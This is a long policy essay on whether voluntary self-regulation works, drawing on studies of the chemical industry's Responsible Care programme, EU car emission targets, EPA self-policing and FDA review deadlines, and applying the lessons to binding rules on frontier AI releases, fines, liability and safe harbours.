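### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

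In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

The programme had a lot in common with today's AI safety frameworks. The association told members to keep reducing their waste but let each company decide by how much. Companies graded their own progress once a year and sent the association the results. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

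*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the Responsible Care program cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. US law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, which provided comparable figures for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and tracked whether each plant improved against that benchmark.

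Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that the programme had not caused.

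However, the members were larger and better known from the start, and they polluted more than similar companies, so they may have had harder problems to fix. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it isn't conclusive either.

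Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes joining cheaper for the company but doesn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant can therefore help show the effect of membership itself, provided that Dow doesn't transfer the New Jersey improvements there.

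The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership set a plant back by roughly four years.

One possible reason is that membership made careful and careless companies look alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". A company that had joined could point to its membership when neighbours or campaigners complained, so it had less need to reduce its emissions.

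The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When members were matched with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller effect avoided an estimated $180 million in losses a year.

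The difference may depend on who bears the harm. An explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Shared advice is useful to a company that already wants to prevent the harm. If the same is true of AI, promises should work better against the theft of a company's model weights than against misuse that mainly hurts people outside the company.

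#### Did outside certification help?

The association made independent certification compulsory from 2005, which should have exposed companies that joined only for the label. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

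As Vidovic and colleagues explained in an earlier draft, certification established that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. The auditors didn't check how much a plant polluted. Illinois's AI audits may turn out to have the same weakness.

There are two reasons not to dismiss certification altogether. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have had little left to improve. Two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the association modelled its certification, found that certified plants cut pollution more than others.

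#### Few companies and a strong regulator

AI has far fewer frontier developers than the chemical industry has firms, so AI developers can watch one another more easily. King and Lenox cite American nuclear power as a small industry where self-regulation seems to have worked. Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

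But the nuclear operators had other advantages. Regulation limited competition between them, and the institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI developers compete fiercely, and the United States has no comparable regulator to back up their promises.

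The chemical studies also depended on a law that made every plant report the same kinds of data. Without it, King and Lenox could have counted the companies that had adopted the codes, but they couldn't have measured whether the codes worked. Nobody collects comparable data on the harm AI models do, so an AI programme could be as ineffective as Responsible Care was at reducing pollution and continue for years before anyone could prove it wasn't working.

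### European carmakers and carbon dioxide

European carmakers promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions before a law required them to. In 1998 their association, ACEA, agreed with the European Commission to reduce new cars' average emissions to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average had been 186 in 1995, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to emission rules. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same figure by 2009.

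| Year | Target for the average new car | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 165–170 g/km, an interim voluntary target | About 165 |
| 2008 | 140 g/km, voluntary | About 154 |
| 2015 | 130 g/km, binding | About 120 |

Carmakers reached the interim target but delivered only about 70% of the reduction they had promised for 2008. Part of the progress came from a shift to diesel cars, which emitted less carbon dioxide than petrol cars. Diesel's market share rose from 31% in 2000 to 52% in 2007. The results for 2003 and 2008 combine the European Commission's (2010) figures for each fuel type.

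The voluntary target applied to the association's members collectively. A maker of large cars with high fuel consumption could hope that makers of small ones would bring the average down, and no single company had broken its promise when the industry missed the target. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says that recognition of this failure inspired the law.

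The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an emissions limit for each manufacturer, adjusted for the weight of its cars. The limit applied to 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015, according to the IEA's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*. A manufacturer that exceeded its limit had to pay a penalty on every car it registered: €5 for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A manufacturer that was 5 grams over and sold a million cars would owe €235 million. California's maximum fine for an AI developer is $1 million per violation, however many people use the model.

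Official emissions fell about twice as fast under the law. Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force* records a drop from 186 g/km in 1995 to 158 in 2007, or about 2.3 grams a year. Between 2007 and 2015 emissions fell by nearly 5 grams a year. The law covered every large carmaker, so there is no uncovered group for comparison. Transport & Environment also mentions record oil prices and new emissions-based car taxes, which would have encouraged people to buy more efficient cars even without the law.

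#### The laboratory and the road

Much of the improvement in official emissions figures did not occur on the road. The regulator measured emissions in a laboratory, and carmakers prepared cars for the test, for instance by pumping up the tyres. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015.

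The official average fell from 170 g/km in 2001 to 120 in 2015, a drop of 50 grams. Raising those figures by the estimated 9% for 2001 and 42% for 2015 gives about 185 and 170 g/km on the road, a drop of only 15.

The binding limit worked, but part of the improvement was only in test results. This is a serious concern for AI, because developers can also train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer elsewhere. The European regulators' test became steadily less accurate even though they had decades of experience with engines and could express the harm as a single number, and AI regulators have neither of these advantages.

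The timetable is harder to apply to AI. Carmakers had six years between the law and the full limit because new cars take years to design. An AI rule with the same schedule would take full effect after developers had replaced their models many times. The two industries are more alike in their number of companies. A few large groups made most of Europe's cars, and even they found it hard to keep a collective promise.

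### When do companies keep a promise to police themselves?

American factories provide the most direct test of whether promises work better alongside law. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived certain penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly, fix them and take steps to prevent a repeat. A company that uses this policy is in effect promising to police itself, though it may only want the lower penalty.

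Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They examined whether facilities that had committed to regulate themselves improved their compliance more than facilities that hadn't. They also tested whether any improvement depended on how closely regulators were watching the facility and its competitors, whether regulators had explicitly threatened the facility before it committed, and how well it had obeyed the law in the past.

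Invented figures can show why this design is useful. Suppose that where inspections are frequent, violations fall from 10 to 6 at facilities that made the promise and from 10 to 9 at those that didn't, so the promise accounts for 3 fewer violations. Where inspections are rare, violations fall from 10 to 9 in both groups, so the promise accounts for none. Comparing only the frequently inspected facilities with the rest would mix up the effect of inspections with the effect of the promise. Short and Toffel asked whether the promise itself achieved more when an inspector was likely to visit.

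Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on their promises when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The finding about competitors fits the two-company example earlier in this report. A company has less to lose by being careful if it knows that an inspector is also checking its rival. But regulators didn't choose at random whom to watch, so heavily inspected industries may have had other reasons to keep their promises.

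Facilities were also more likely to keep promises they had made without an explicit threat from regulators. This is compatible with the result on inspections because the two kinds of pressure work differently. Routine inspections apply to everyone and give willing companies a reason to keep up their efforts. A company that makes a promise under threat may do just enough to make the threat go away. Companies that volunteered without a threat may also have been more committed to begin with.

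Some recent AI promises are of the less reliable kind. For example, Anthropic promised to expand officials' early access while Fable 5 was off the market. But this promise may hold up better than a promise to improve internal procedures, because officials can easily see whether they have received access. The result on poor compliers is also discouraging, because the developers that most need to improve may be the least likely to keep their promises. Z.ai, which missed its Seoul deadline, may be an example.

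Regulators can undermine this combination of promises and inspections by trusting companies too early. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Officials who stop checking because a company has made a promise remove one of the conditions that made the company likely to keep it.

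The general lesson probably applies to AI better than the details do. Clean Air Act inspectors visited many facilities and could judge them against legal limits. An inspector at an AI company would have fewer settled standards to apply and would need access to unreleased models and internal records. The EU's AI Office can now demand some of this access, but California's law doesn't provide for routine inspections.

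### Drug reviewers and their deadlines

Pressure to be quick can affect a regulator even when companies need its approval before selling a product, a requirement that should remove their advantage from rushing. The United States requires this approval for new medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees to fund faster reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. After Congress revised the law in 1997, the deadline was 10 months for standard drugs and 6 months for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

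Average review time did fall, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. This benefited patients who were waiting for treatment.

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard investigated the drawbacks of the FDA's review deadlines. They collected approval times for all drugs with a new active ingredient that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and found that once there were deadlines, approvals began to bunch up just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

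Carpenter said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, and two to seven times as likely to need a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Carpenter was more cautious about the cause and told the Harvard News Office (2008) that last-minute approvals "might lead to unintended consequences".

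Extra review time seems to have helped. Difficult drugs may be more dangerous, and they take longer to review, so they may also be more likely to run up against a deadline. If that explained the problems, drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many, since many of those were difficult too. But the comparison group included these late approvals and still did better.

FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, arguing that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the differences were no longer statistically significant after correction. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors but said the link remained. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

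Small errors in grouping drugs matter here because the FDA withdraws very few. Suppose 6 of 100 drugs approved just before a deadline are later withdrawn, compared with 4 of 200 others. The first group's withdrawal rate is three times as high. If two of those six withdrawn drugs belong in the second group, the rate is only about 1.4 times as high. The evidence that approvals bunch before deadlines is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how dangerous those approvals are.

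A fixed time limit on government reviews of AI models could create the same pressure. The voluntary 30-day review of June 2026 carries less of this risk, but a law that turned it into an approval deadline would reward reviewers for finishing on time. OpenAI's launch date for GPT-4o put its safety reviewers under similar pressure. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his colleagues recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". The EU's AI Office would find that difficult with its present resources.

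Drug reviewers have advantages that AI reviewers don't. They receive results from clinical trials designed to answer specific safety questions, and they can learn from side effects that doctors report over many years. Even so, it took more than a decade of approvals under deadlines to produce a finding that researchers and the FDA could still argue about. Frontier developers release far fewer models than there were drugs in that study, and they often replace a model within months. If hurried reviews made AI releases more dangerous, there might never be enough similar cases to show it.

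## What is the case against binding rules on releases?

Few critics of AI regulation reject every binding rule. Many accept some duty to test models or publish the results, and object mainly to licensing, under which a developer can't release a model until the government approves it. An argument that works against licensing may be weak against a disclosure requirement.

### Who objects to what

The Trump administration has been the most explicit in ruling out licensing. Its June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), credits America's lead in AI partly to the country's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and states that nothing in the order's review scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". When the White House presented its accord with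 AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But the administration wants some national rules. It tried to override state AI laws in December 2025 and asked Congress for a uniform national standard the following March, as Koonin recounts in a paper for the Hoover Institution.

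The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a similar position. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Cato's October assessment of the accord, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left questions unanswered. Four days earlier, Londono (2026) had written in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law could help both consumers and industry if it replaced state laws. After the November elections, Londono (2026) again favoured "light-touch" regulation over heavy-handed rules in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

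Companies differ too. Meta rejects review before release, according to Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, a comparison of five developers. The Canadian developer Cohere accepts that AI needs guardrails but doesn't want its largest competitors to write them, as its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, explained in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*

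| Who | Main objection | What they accept | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Licensing | Voluntary review; one national standard | Has made American leadership in AI a political goal |
| David Sacks, an adviser to Trump | Reviews that could turn into licensing | Unclear, since he opposed even a voluntary review | Venture capitalist who invests in technology |
| Cato Institute | Heavy-handed rules and differing state laws | A light federal law | Favours limited government on principle |
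| Cohere | Rules that the leading companies write | Guardrails based on evidence | Competes with those companies |
| Meta | Review before release | Giving officials partly trained models and technical staff | Would have to delay its own models |

### Regulators know less than developers

A developer works with a model for months before any official sees it, and understands it far better than officials do. If a legislature writes today's tests into law, developers may soon spend time on tests that no longer reveal anything. Anthropic's models became too capable for its quick tests of biological knowledge within a few years, and China's precise pass marks are mostly for things other than dangerous capabilities. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems.

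Government agencies may also have too few staff to review models. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be reviewing about six models at any one time if each review took 90 days, and about two if it took 30. The Institute for Security and Technology, also a think tank, warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a requirement to pass government tests is only as effective as the testing agency's capacity allows. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

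The best reply is that lawmakers needn't specify the tests. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, co-written by former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler, recommends that government act less as "a dictator of practices" and more as an overseer of safety standards. It starts from the duty of care, an old legal principle that anyone who provides a product must anticipate and reduce the harm it may cause, and that duty still applies when a test goes out of date.

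Other industries already combine private expertise with public authority. CEPA's *A High-Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* proposes a body like the one for the American electricity grid, where industry experts draft standards under government oversight. Lawfare recommends FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, as a model. FINRA's rules bind its members, but the government can approve or change them.

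These arrangements still require an official who can tell a good test from a poor one. The knowledge gap is therefore a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, and a reason to delay licensing until an agency has enough staff. It is a weak objection to requiring disclosure, since officials know so little partly because companies don't have to tell them more. Even well-informed developers have a reason to interpret doubtful results in their own favour.

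### Workable rules come from practice

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher and forecaster, gives a more constructive argument for waiting. Writing from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how a practice can become law:

1. A company writes a policy for itself, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy.
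2. Governments and companies agree on broad goals, as they did in Seoul.
3. Companies find out which practices work, and the best become normal across the industry.
4. If too few companies follow them, or they prove insufficient, legislators turn them into binding rules and perhaps add others.

Aviation developed roughly like this, with airlines adopting safety practices through their own associations that later formed the basis of federal rules. Wildeford contrasts this with the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires environmental reviews of federal projects. Its full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects, so a law meant to protect the environment has harmed it.

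He also thinks existing law covers more than it seems to. When a political consultant used a faked recording of President Biden's voice to discourage voters in New Hampshire, regulators used a 1991 law against certain automated calls to fine the consultant $6 million and the company that transmitted the calls $1 million. In negligence cases, courts often ask what similar companies normally do, so a voluntary practice can become something close to a legal standard once enough companies adopt it.

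Wildeford also answers much of the case against binding rules. Companies abandon promises, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Competition gives each company a reason to cut corners. The aviation industry also had decades to learn from its mistakes. A dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a sufficiently bad AI accident might leave no opportunity to pass one. He concludes that voluntary commitments will probably have to become binding.

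His argument is therefore mainly about timing, and some of the trial period is already over. Developers have published safety frameworks since 2023, so legislators now know that companies can publish them. Legislators know much less about where to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic found such thresholds ambiguous even after years of using them.

A trial also needs somebody to measure the results, as researchers did with Responsible Care. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), from the American nonprofit BBB National Programs, argues that voluntary review of AI helps governments and companies exchange information, but that accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to check conduct against promises.

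BBB National Programs prefers independent self-regulation, which falls somewhere between company promises and law. The organisation has an interest in this approach, since it has run such programmes for more than 50 years, according to its *Cross-Border Industry Self-Regulation*. Its distinction between company promises and independent self-regulation is still useful. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as the most robust attempt yet at self-governance for frontier models, but acknowledges that the project has no authority to block a launch.

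Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. Learning from practice is a limited way to achieve this, because companies mostly discover rules that are acceptable to them. They are unlikely to discover the value of a six-month delay that none of them could sustain alone. Voluntary schemes may also reduce political support for legislation, as Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* warns, in which case a trial of voluntary rules might never lead to a law.

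### Rules may protect the largest companies

Complying with a law takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If lawyers, tests and audits cost $5 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company that brings in $100 million and 0.05% for one that brings in $10 billion. The larger company may welcome the law if it drives out competitors.

Sacks suspects something of this kind. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", which means companies gaining control of the rules meant to restrain them. Cohere's Gomez accuses the dominant American developers of using fear to win an exemption from competition rules, and calls the result a cartel.

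He cites two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating firms official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. Companies paid these firms to rate their bonds. Twenty-five years later still only three firms had that status, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers should decide who could sell and repair them.

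Gomez has a commercial interest in this debate, since his company, Cohere, sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. In June he warned that depending on foreign AI was a security risk (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). That warning is also a good sales argument for a company outside the United States. But a commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and Sacks and the large developers have interests too.

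Lawmakers can avoid much of the cost by exempting small companies. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois largely do this already, and complying with all three costs less because they are similar. Costs could rise if other states pass different rules, which is why Cato wants one federal law. The five large developers also disagree with each other, so they wouldn't make a very effective cartel. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic wants an agency that can block releases, Google prefers that developers certify themselves, and Meta rejects pre-release review altogether.

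Keeping rules voluntary doesn't prevent capture either. Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the White House accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Görgen (2026) adds in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Gomez would probably agree, since *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported his view that a small group of companies shouldn't be left in charge of AI safety. His objection therefore applies at least as strongly to self-regulation as to law.

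The history of the credit-rating firms is still a serious reason to worry about auditors. Illinois will also let developers pay their auditors, though the payment can't depend on the audit's result. A law that requires audits without publishing open criteria for becoming an auditor could repeat the mistake made with the credit-rating firms in 1975.

### Foreign rivals and open weights

The administration's main argument is that delaying American releases would help China. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of the executive order about three hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Sacks had called him that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review could turn into licensing, although the draft explicitly ruled that out, and that this could slow American developers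 and give China the lead.

According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials wanted to cut the draft order's 90-day review to 14 days. Trump approved 30 days in June. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks the United States could lose its lead if releases are delayed by even a month, though Meta would also lose a month of sales.

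Whether Zuckerberg's fear is justified depends on whether delays accumulate. Suppose American models reach the public six months before equivalent Chinese ones, and every American release has to wait a month for review. The lead falls to five months and stays there, because developers can train the next model while officials examine the current one. It would keep shrinking only if each review also slowed the next model, for instance by depriving the company of revenue or user feedback. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast race, but think the security benefit is worth it.

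Open weights strengthen the case against binding rules. An American rule can delay the release of an American chatbot, but it can't recall weights that a foreign developer has already published. If customers switch to a foreign model with weaker safeguards, the rule could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

Other countries may adopt similar rules, which would weaken this objection. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call has no legal force, but it suggests that American developers wouldn't be the only ones to face such tests. China already requires companies to get approval for public chatbots, though mostly for political reasons.

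The US government has also accepted a setback to its lead when it considered the danger serious enough. The June order cut foreign customers off from Anthropic's newest models. In *Emergency Pod*, an interview with Chris McGuire, Schneider (2026) notes the complaint that Canadians couldn't use these models while loopholes still let the chips needed to build them reach China.

The argument about rivals is strongest against long reviews of abilities that foreign models already have. It is much weaker against disclosure requirements, since a company can write its safety report while it runs the tests. Detailed reports could help competitors, but a law can exempt trade secrets, as California's does.

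### A power to stop releases can be abused

The June order against Anthropic is a recent example of what opponents of licensing fear. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, without notice or published criteria, and rested on a third party's claim. ChinaTalk, the publication behind Schneider's interview, reported that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had apparently helped to trigger the order. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells its own models.

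Anthropic already had a dispute with the government. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to be given that label. This doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation, since the government had a specific security concern, but outsiders can't rule it out without published criteria.

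Even voluntary review can give officials a way to favour some companies. Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models the scheme covers, and officials help developers choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that this lets the government choose which companies succeed.

The best reply is that refusing to pass a licensing law doesn't keep the government out of release decisions. Officials stopped Fable 5 without one, by stretching export controls. Two weeks before the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that a crisis would lead to overreach. They called access that officials negotiate case by case "opaque and essentially lawless," a phrase they borrowed from Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser.

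Frazier (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the Cato Institute the day after the order. Frazier called the government's justifications questionable and said the episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass a framework. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal.

This remains the most serious objection to licensing. A new statute would add to the government's powers, and officials could still use export controls unless Congress limited those too. An official who dislikes a company could also delay its model with a slow review, without ever refusing a license. The appeal would have to be very quick, since the June order lasted only 18 days. The danger is smaller with disclosure laws, because an attorney general who enforces them unfairly can impose a fine but can't keep a model off the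 market. Some danger remains, as shown by OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out.

### Delay has victims too

If a model can help a hospital find a flaw in its computer systems, a month's delay gives attackers another month to find it first. Wildeford gives the example of self-driving cars, which he thinks are probably already safer than human drivers but face such high standards that few people can use them. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people an earlier release would have saved. Regulators have a reason to be too slow, because they can expect public criticism for approving a dangerous product but usually not for delaying a useful one.

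Delaying a release for review is worthwhile only if the review prevents more expected harm than the delay causes. Suppose a new model would prevent $100 million of losses from cyberattacks each month, but might also cause a $20 billion disaster. A one-month review that reduces the chance of the disaster by 1 percentage point prevents an expected loss of $200 million, twice what the delay costs. If it reduces the chance by only 0.2 points, it prevents an expected loss of $40 million, and the delay does more harm than good. The break-even point is half a percentage point. Officials rarely know such figures even approximately, which should make both supporters and opponents of binding rules less confident.

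Early access for selected users can improve this trade-off. If organisations responsible for 70% of the benefit can use the model during the review, the delay costs only $30 million, and a reduction of 0.15 points is enough to justify the delay. Project Glasswing worked roughly this way without a law, and the June executive order also provides for early access by trusted partners. The export control order worsened the trade-off because it cut off defenders too.

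LawAI, a research institute, argues that some policies would meaningfully increase safety without significantly slowing innovation, and that governments should adopt them aggressively. Whistleblower protection is one plausible example, since it lets staff report dangers without requiring companies to delay releases.

Early access still tends to favour large organisations, which have the staff to use a new model and the contacts to get it. The June executive order tells agencies to make defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If agencies don't do this, any delay will harm these organisations most, because attackers can target them as easily as they can target a large bank.

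## How could regulation make caution pay?

In the two-company example, each company gains 15.5 by rushing, whatever its rival does. Regulation can make caution more profitable by making rushing cost a company more than 15.5, or by stopping both companies from getting a head start. The figures are invented, but they show what each kind of rule has to achieve. The last column of the table below converts them to dollars for a market worth $10 billion.

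| What changes | When waiting becomes the better choice | In a $10 billion market |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty that regulators always impose | It exceeds 15.5 | $1.55 billion |
| A penalty that regulators impose one time in four | It exceeds 62 | $6.2 billion |
| Liability for harm to the public | The company pays more than about 43% of the public's loss | $17.2 billion of a $40 billion accident |
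| A testing period for both companies | Neither can release early | No payment, and each company gains $450 million |
| A broken promise | It costs more than 15.5 in lost business | $1.55 billion |

### Fines, liability, waiting and reputation

A fine's effect depends on its size and on the chance of having to pay it. If regulators catch only one rushed release in four, the fine has to exceed 62, nearly as much as the 65 that a company gets by rushing alone.

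Actual fines are far smaller. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, or less than one day's revenue, for any developer that could face it. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue, which reaches $1.55 billion only for companies with revenue above about $52 billion, and $6.2 billion only above about $207 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the EU's maximum could deter it. A developer that earned all its revenue in this one market would fall far short of both revenue levels.

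Fines that accumulate daily come closer to making caution pay. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would count each day of a continuing violation separately, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Even at the maximum, a single violation would have to last more than four years for the fines to reach $1.55 billion.

Liability makes the company pay for harm to other people. Rushing raises the public's expected loss from one company's accidents from 4 to 40, and the company would have to pay about 43% of that increase of 36 to cancel out its gain of 15.5 from rushing. But victims have to win in court. If they win full compensation in only four cases in ten, the gain falls by just 14.4, so rushing is still profitable. The company must also be able to afford the damages, and one with $10 billion in assets can't pay $17.2 billion. Lawmakers could require developers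 to carry insurance and pay into a common fund after a serious accident, as American nuclear operators must.

A compulsory testing period removes the temptation to rush instead of outweighing it. If both companies must test for three more months, each gets 49.5 instead of 45, and the public's expected loss falls from 80 to 8. The rule still needs a penalty, because a company that broke it would gain 15.5. Product releases are public, so regulators would almost always catch a company that released early. A penalty slightly above 15.5 or an order to withdraw the model would therefore be enough. Catching a company that uses a model internally is much harder.

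The companies also have to use the extra months for testing. If both delayed release without testing their finished models further, the chance of an accident would stay at 10% and each would still get 45, only three months later.

Reputation can have the same effect as a fine. A company that rushes alone sells 70, so it would have to lose about 22% of those sales for rushing not to pay. If both companies rush, each sells 50 and would have to lose 31% of those sales, but customers who want a careful supplier have none to switch to. A company's promise to be careful therefore restrains it most when its rivals are keeping their own promises.

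These effects add up, so no single one has to be enough on its own. An expected fine of 5, liability of 7.2 (20% of the public's loss) and lost business of 4 total 16.2, which makes waiting the better choice.

### Frameworks and safe harbours

A law that makes companies follow their own safety frameworks penalizes them for breaking their promises. But it also gives them a reason to promise less, as California's law does. A larger fine strengthens that reason unless the law also sets a minimum for what the frameworks must contain.

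A safe harbour rewards caution by giving legal protection to companies that have met a stated standard. Suppose a company is normally liable for the whole public loss, so its expected bill is 4 if it waits and 40 if it rushes. If careful testing earns full protection, the bill for waiting falls to zero and the advantage of caution grows from 36 to 40. The company also knows in advance what it has to do, which it often doesn't under ordinary liability.

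A safe harbour with a poor standard is worse than no safe harbour. If a company can qualify by completing a checklist that leaves the chance of an accident at 10%, it can rush and still pay its victims nothing. The company again gains 15.5 by rushing, and the public loses its right to compensation.

Amodei opposes such protection, writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He wants companies to be regulated and also to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. As a compromise, courts could treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. This would give careful companies some certainty while still letting victims show that the rules had missed an obvious danger.

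### When punishing every risk does harm

Some risks are worth taking, and a regulator may not know in advance which ones. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model to compare punishing every team that takes risks with punishing only those that did so after promising not to.

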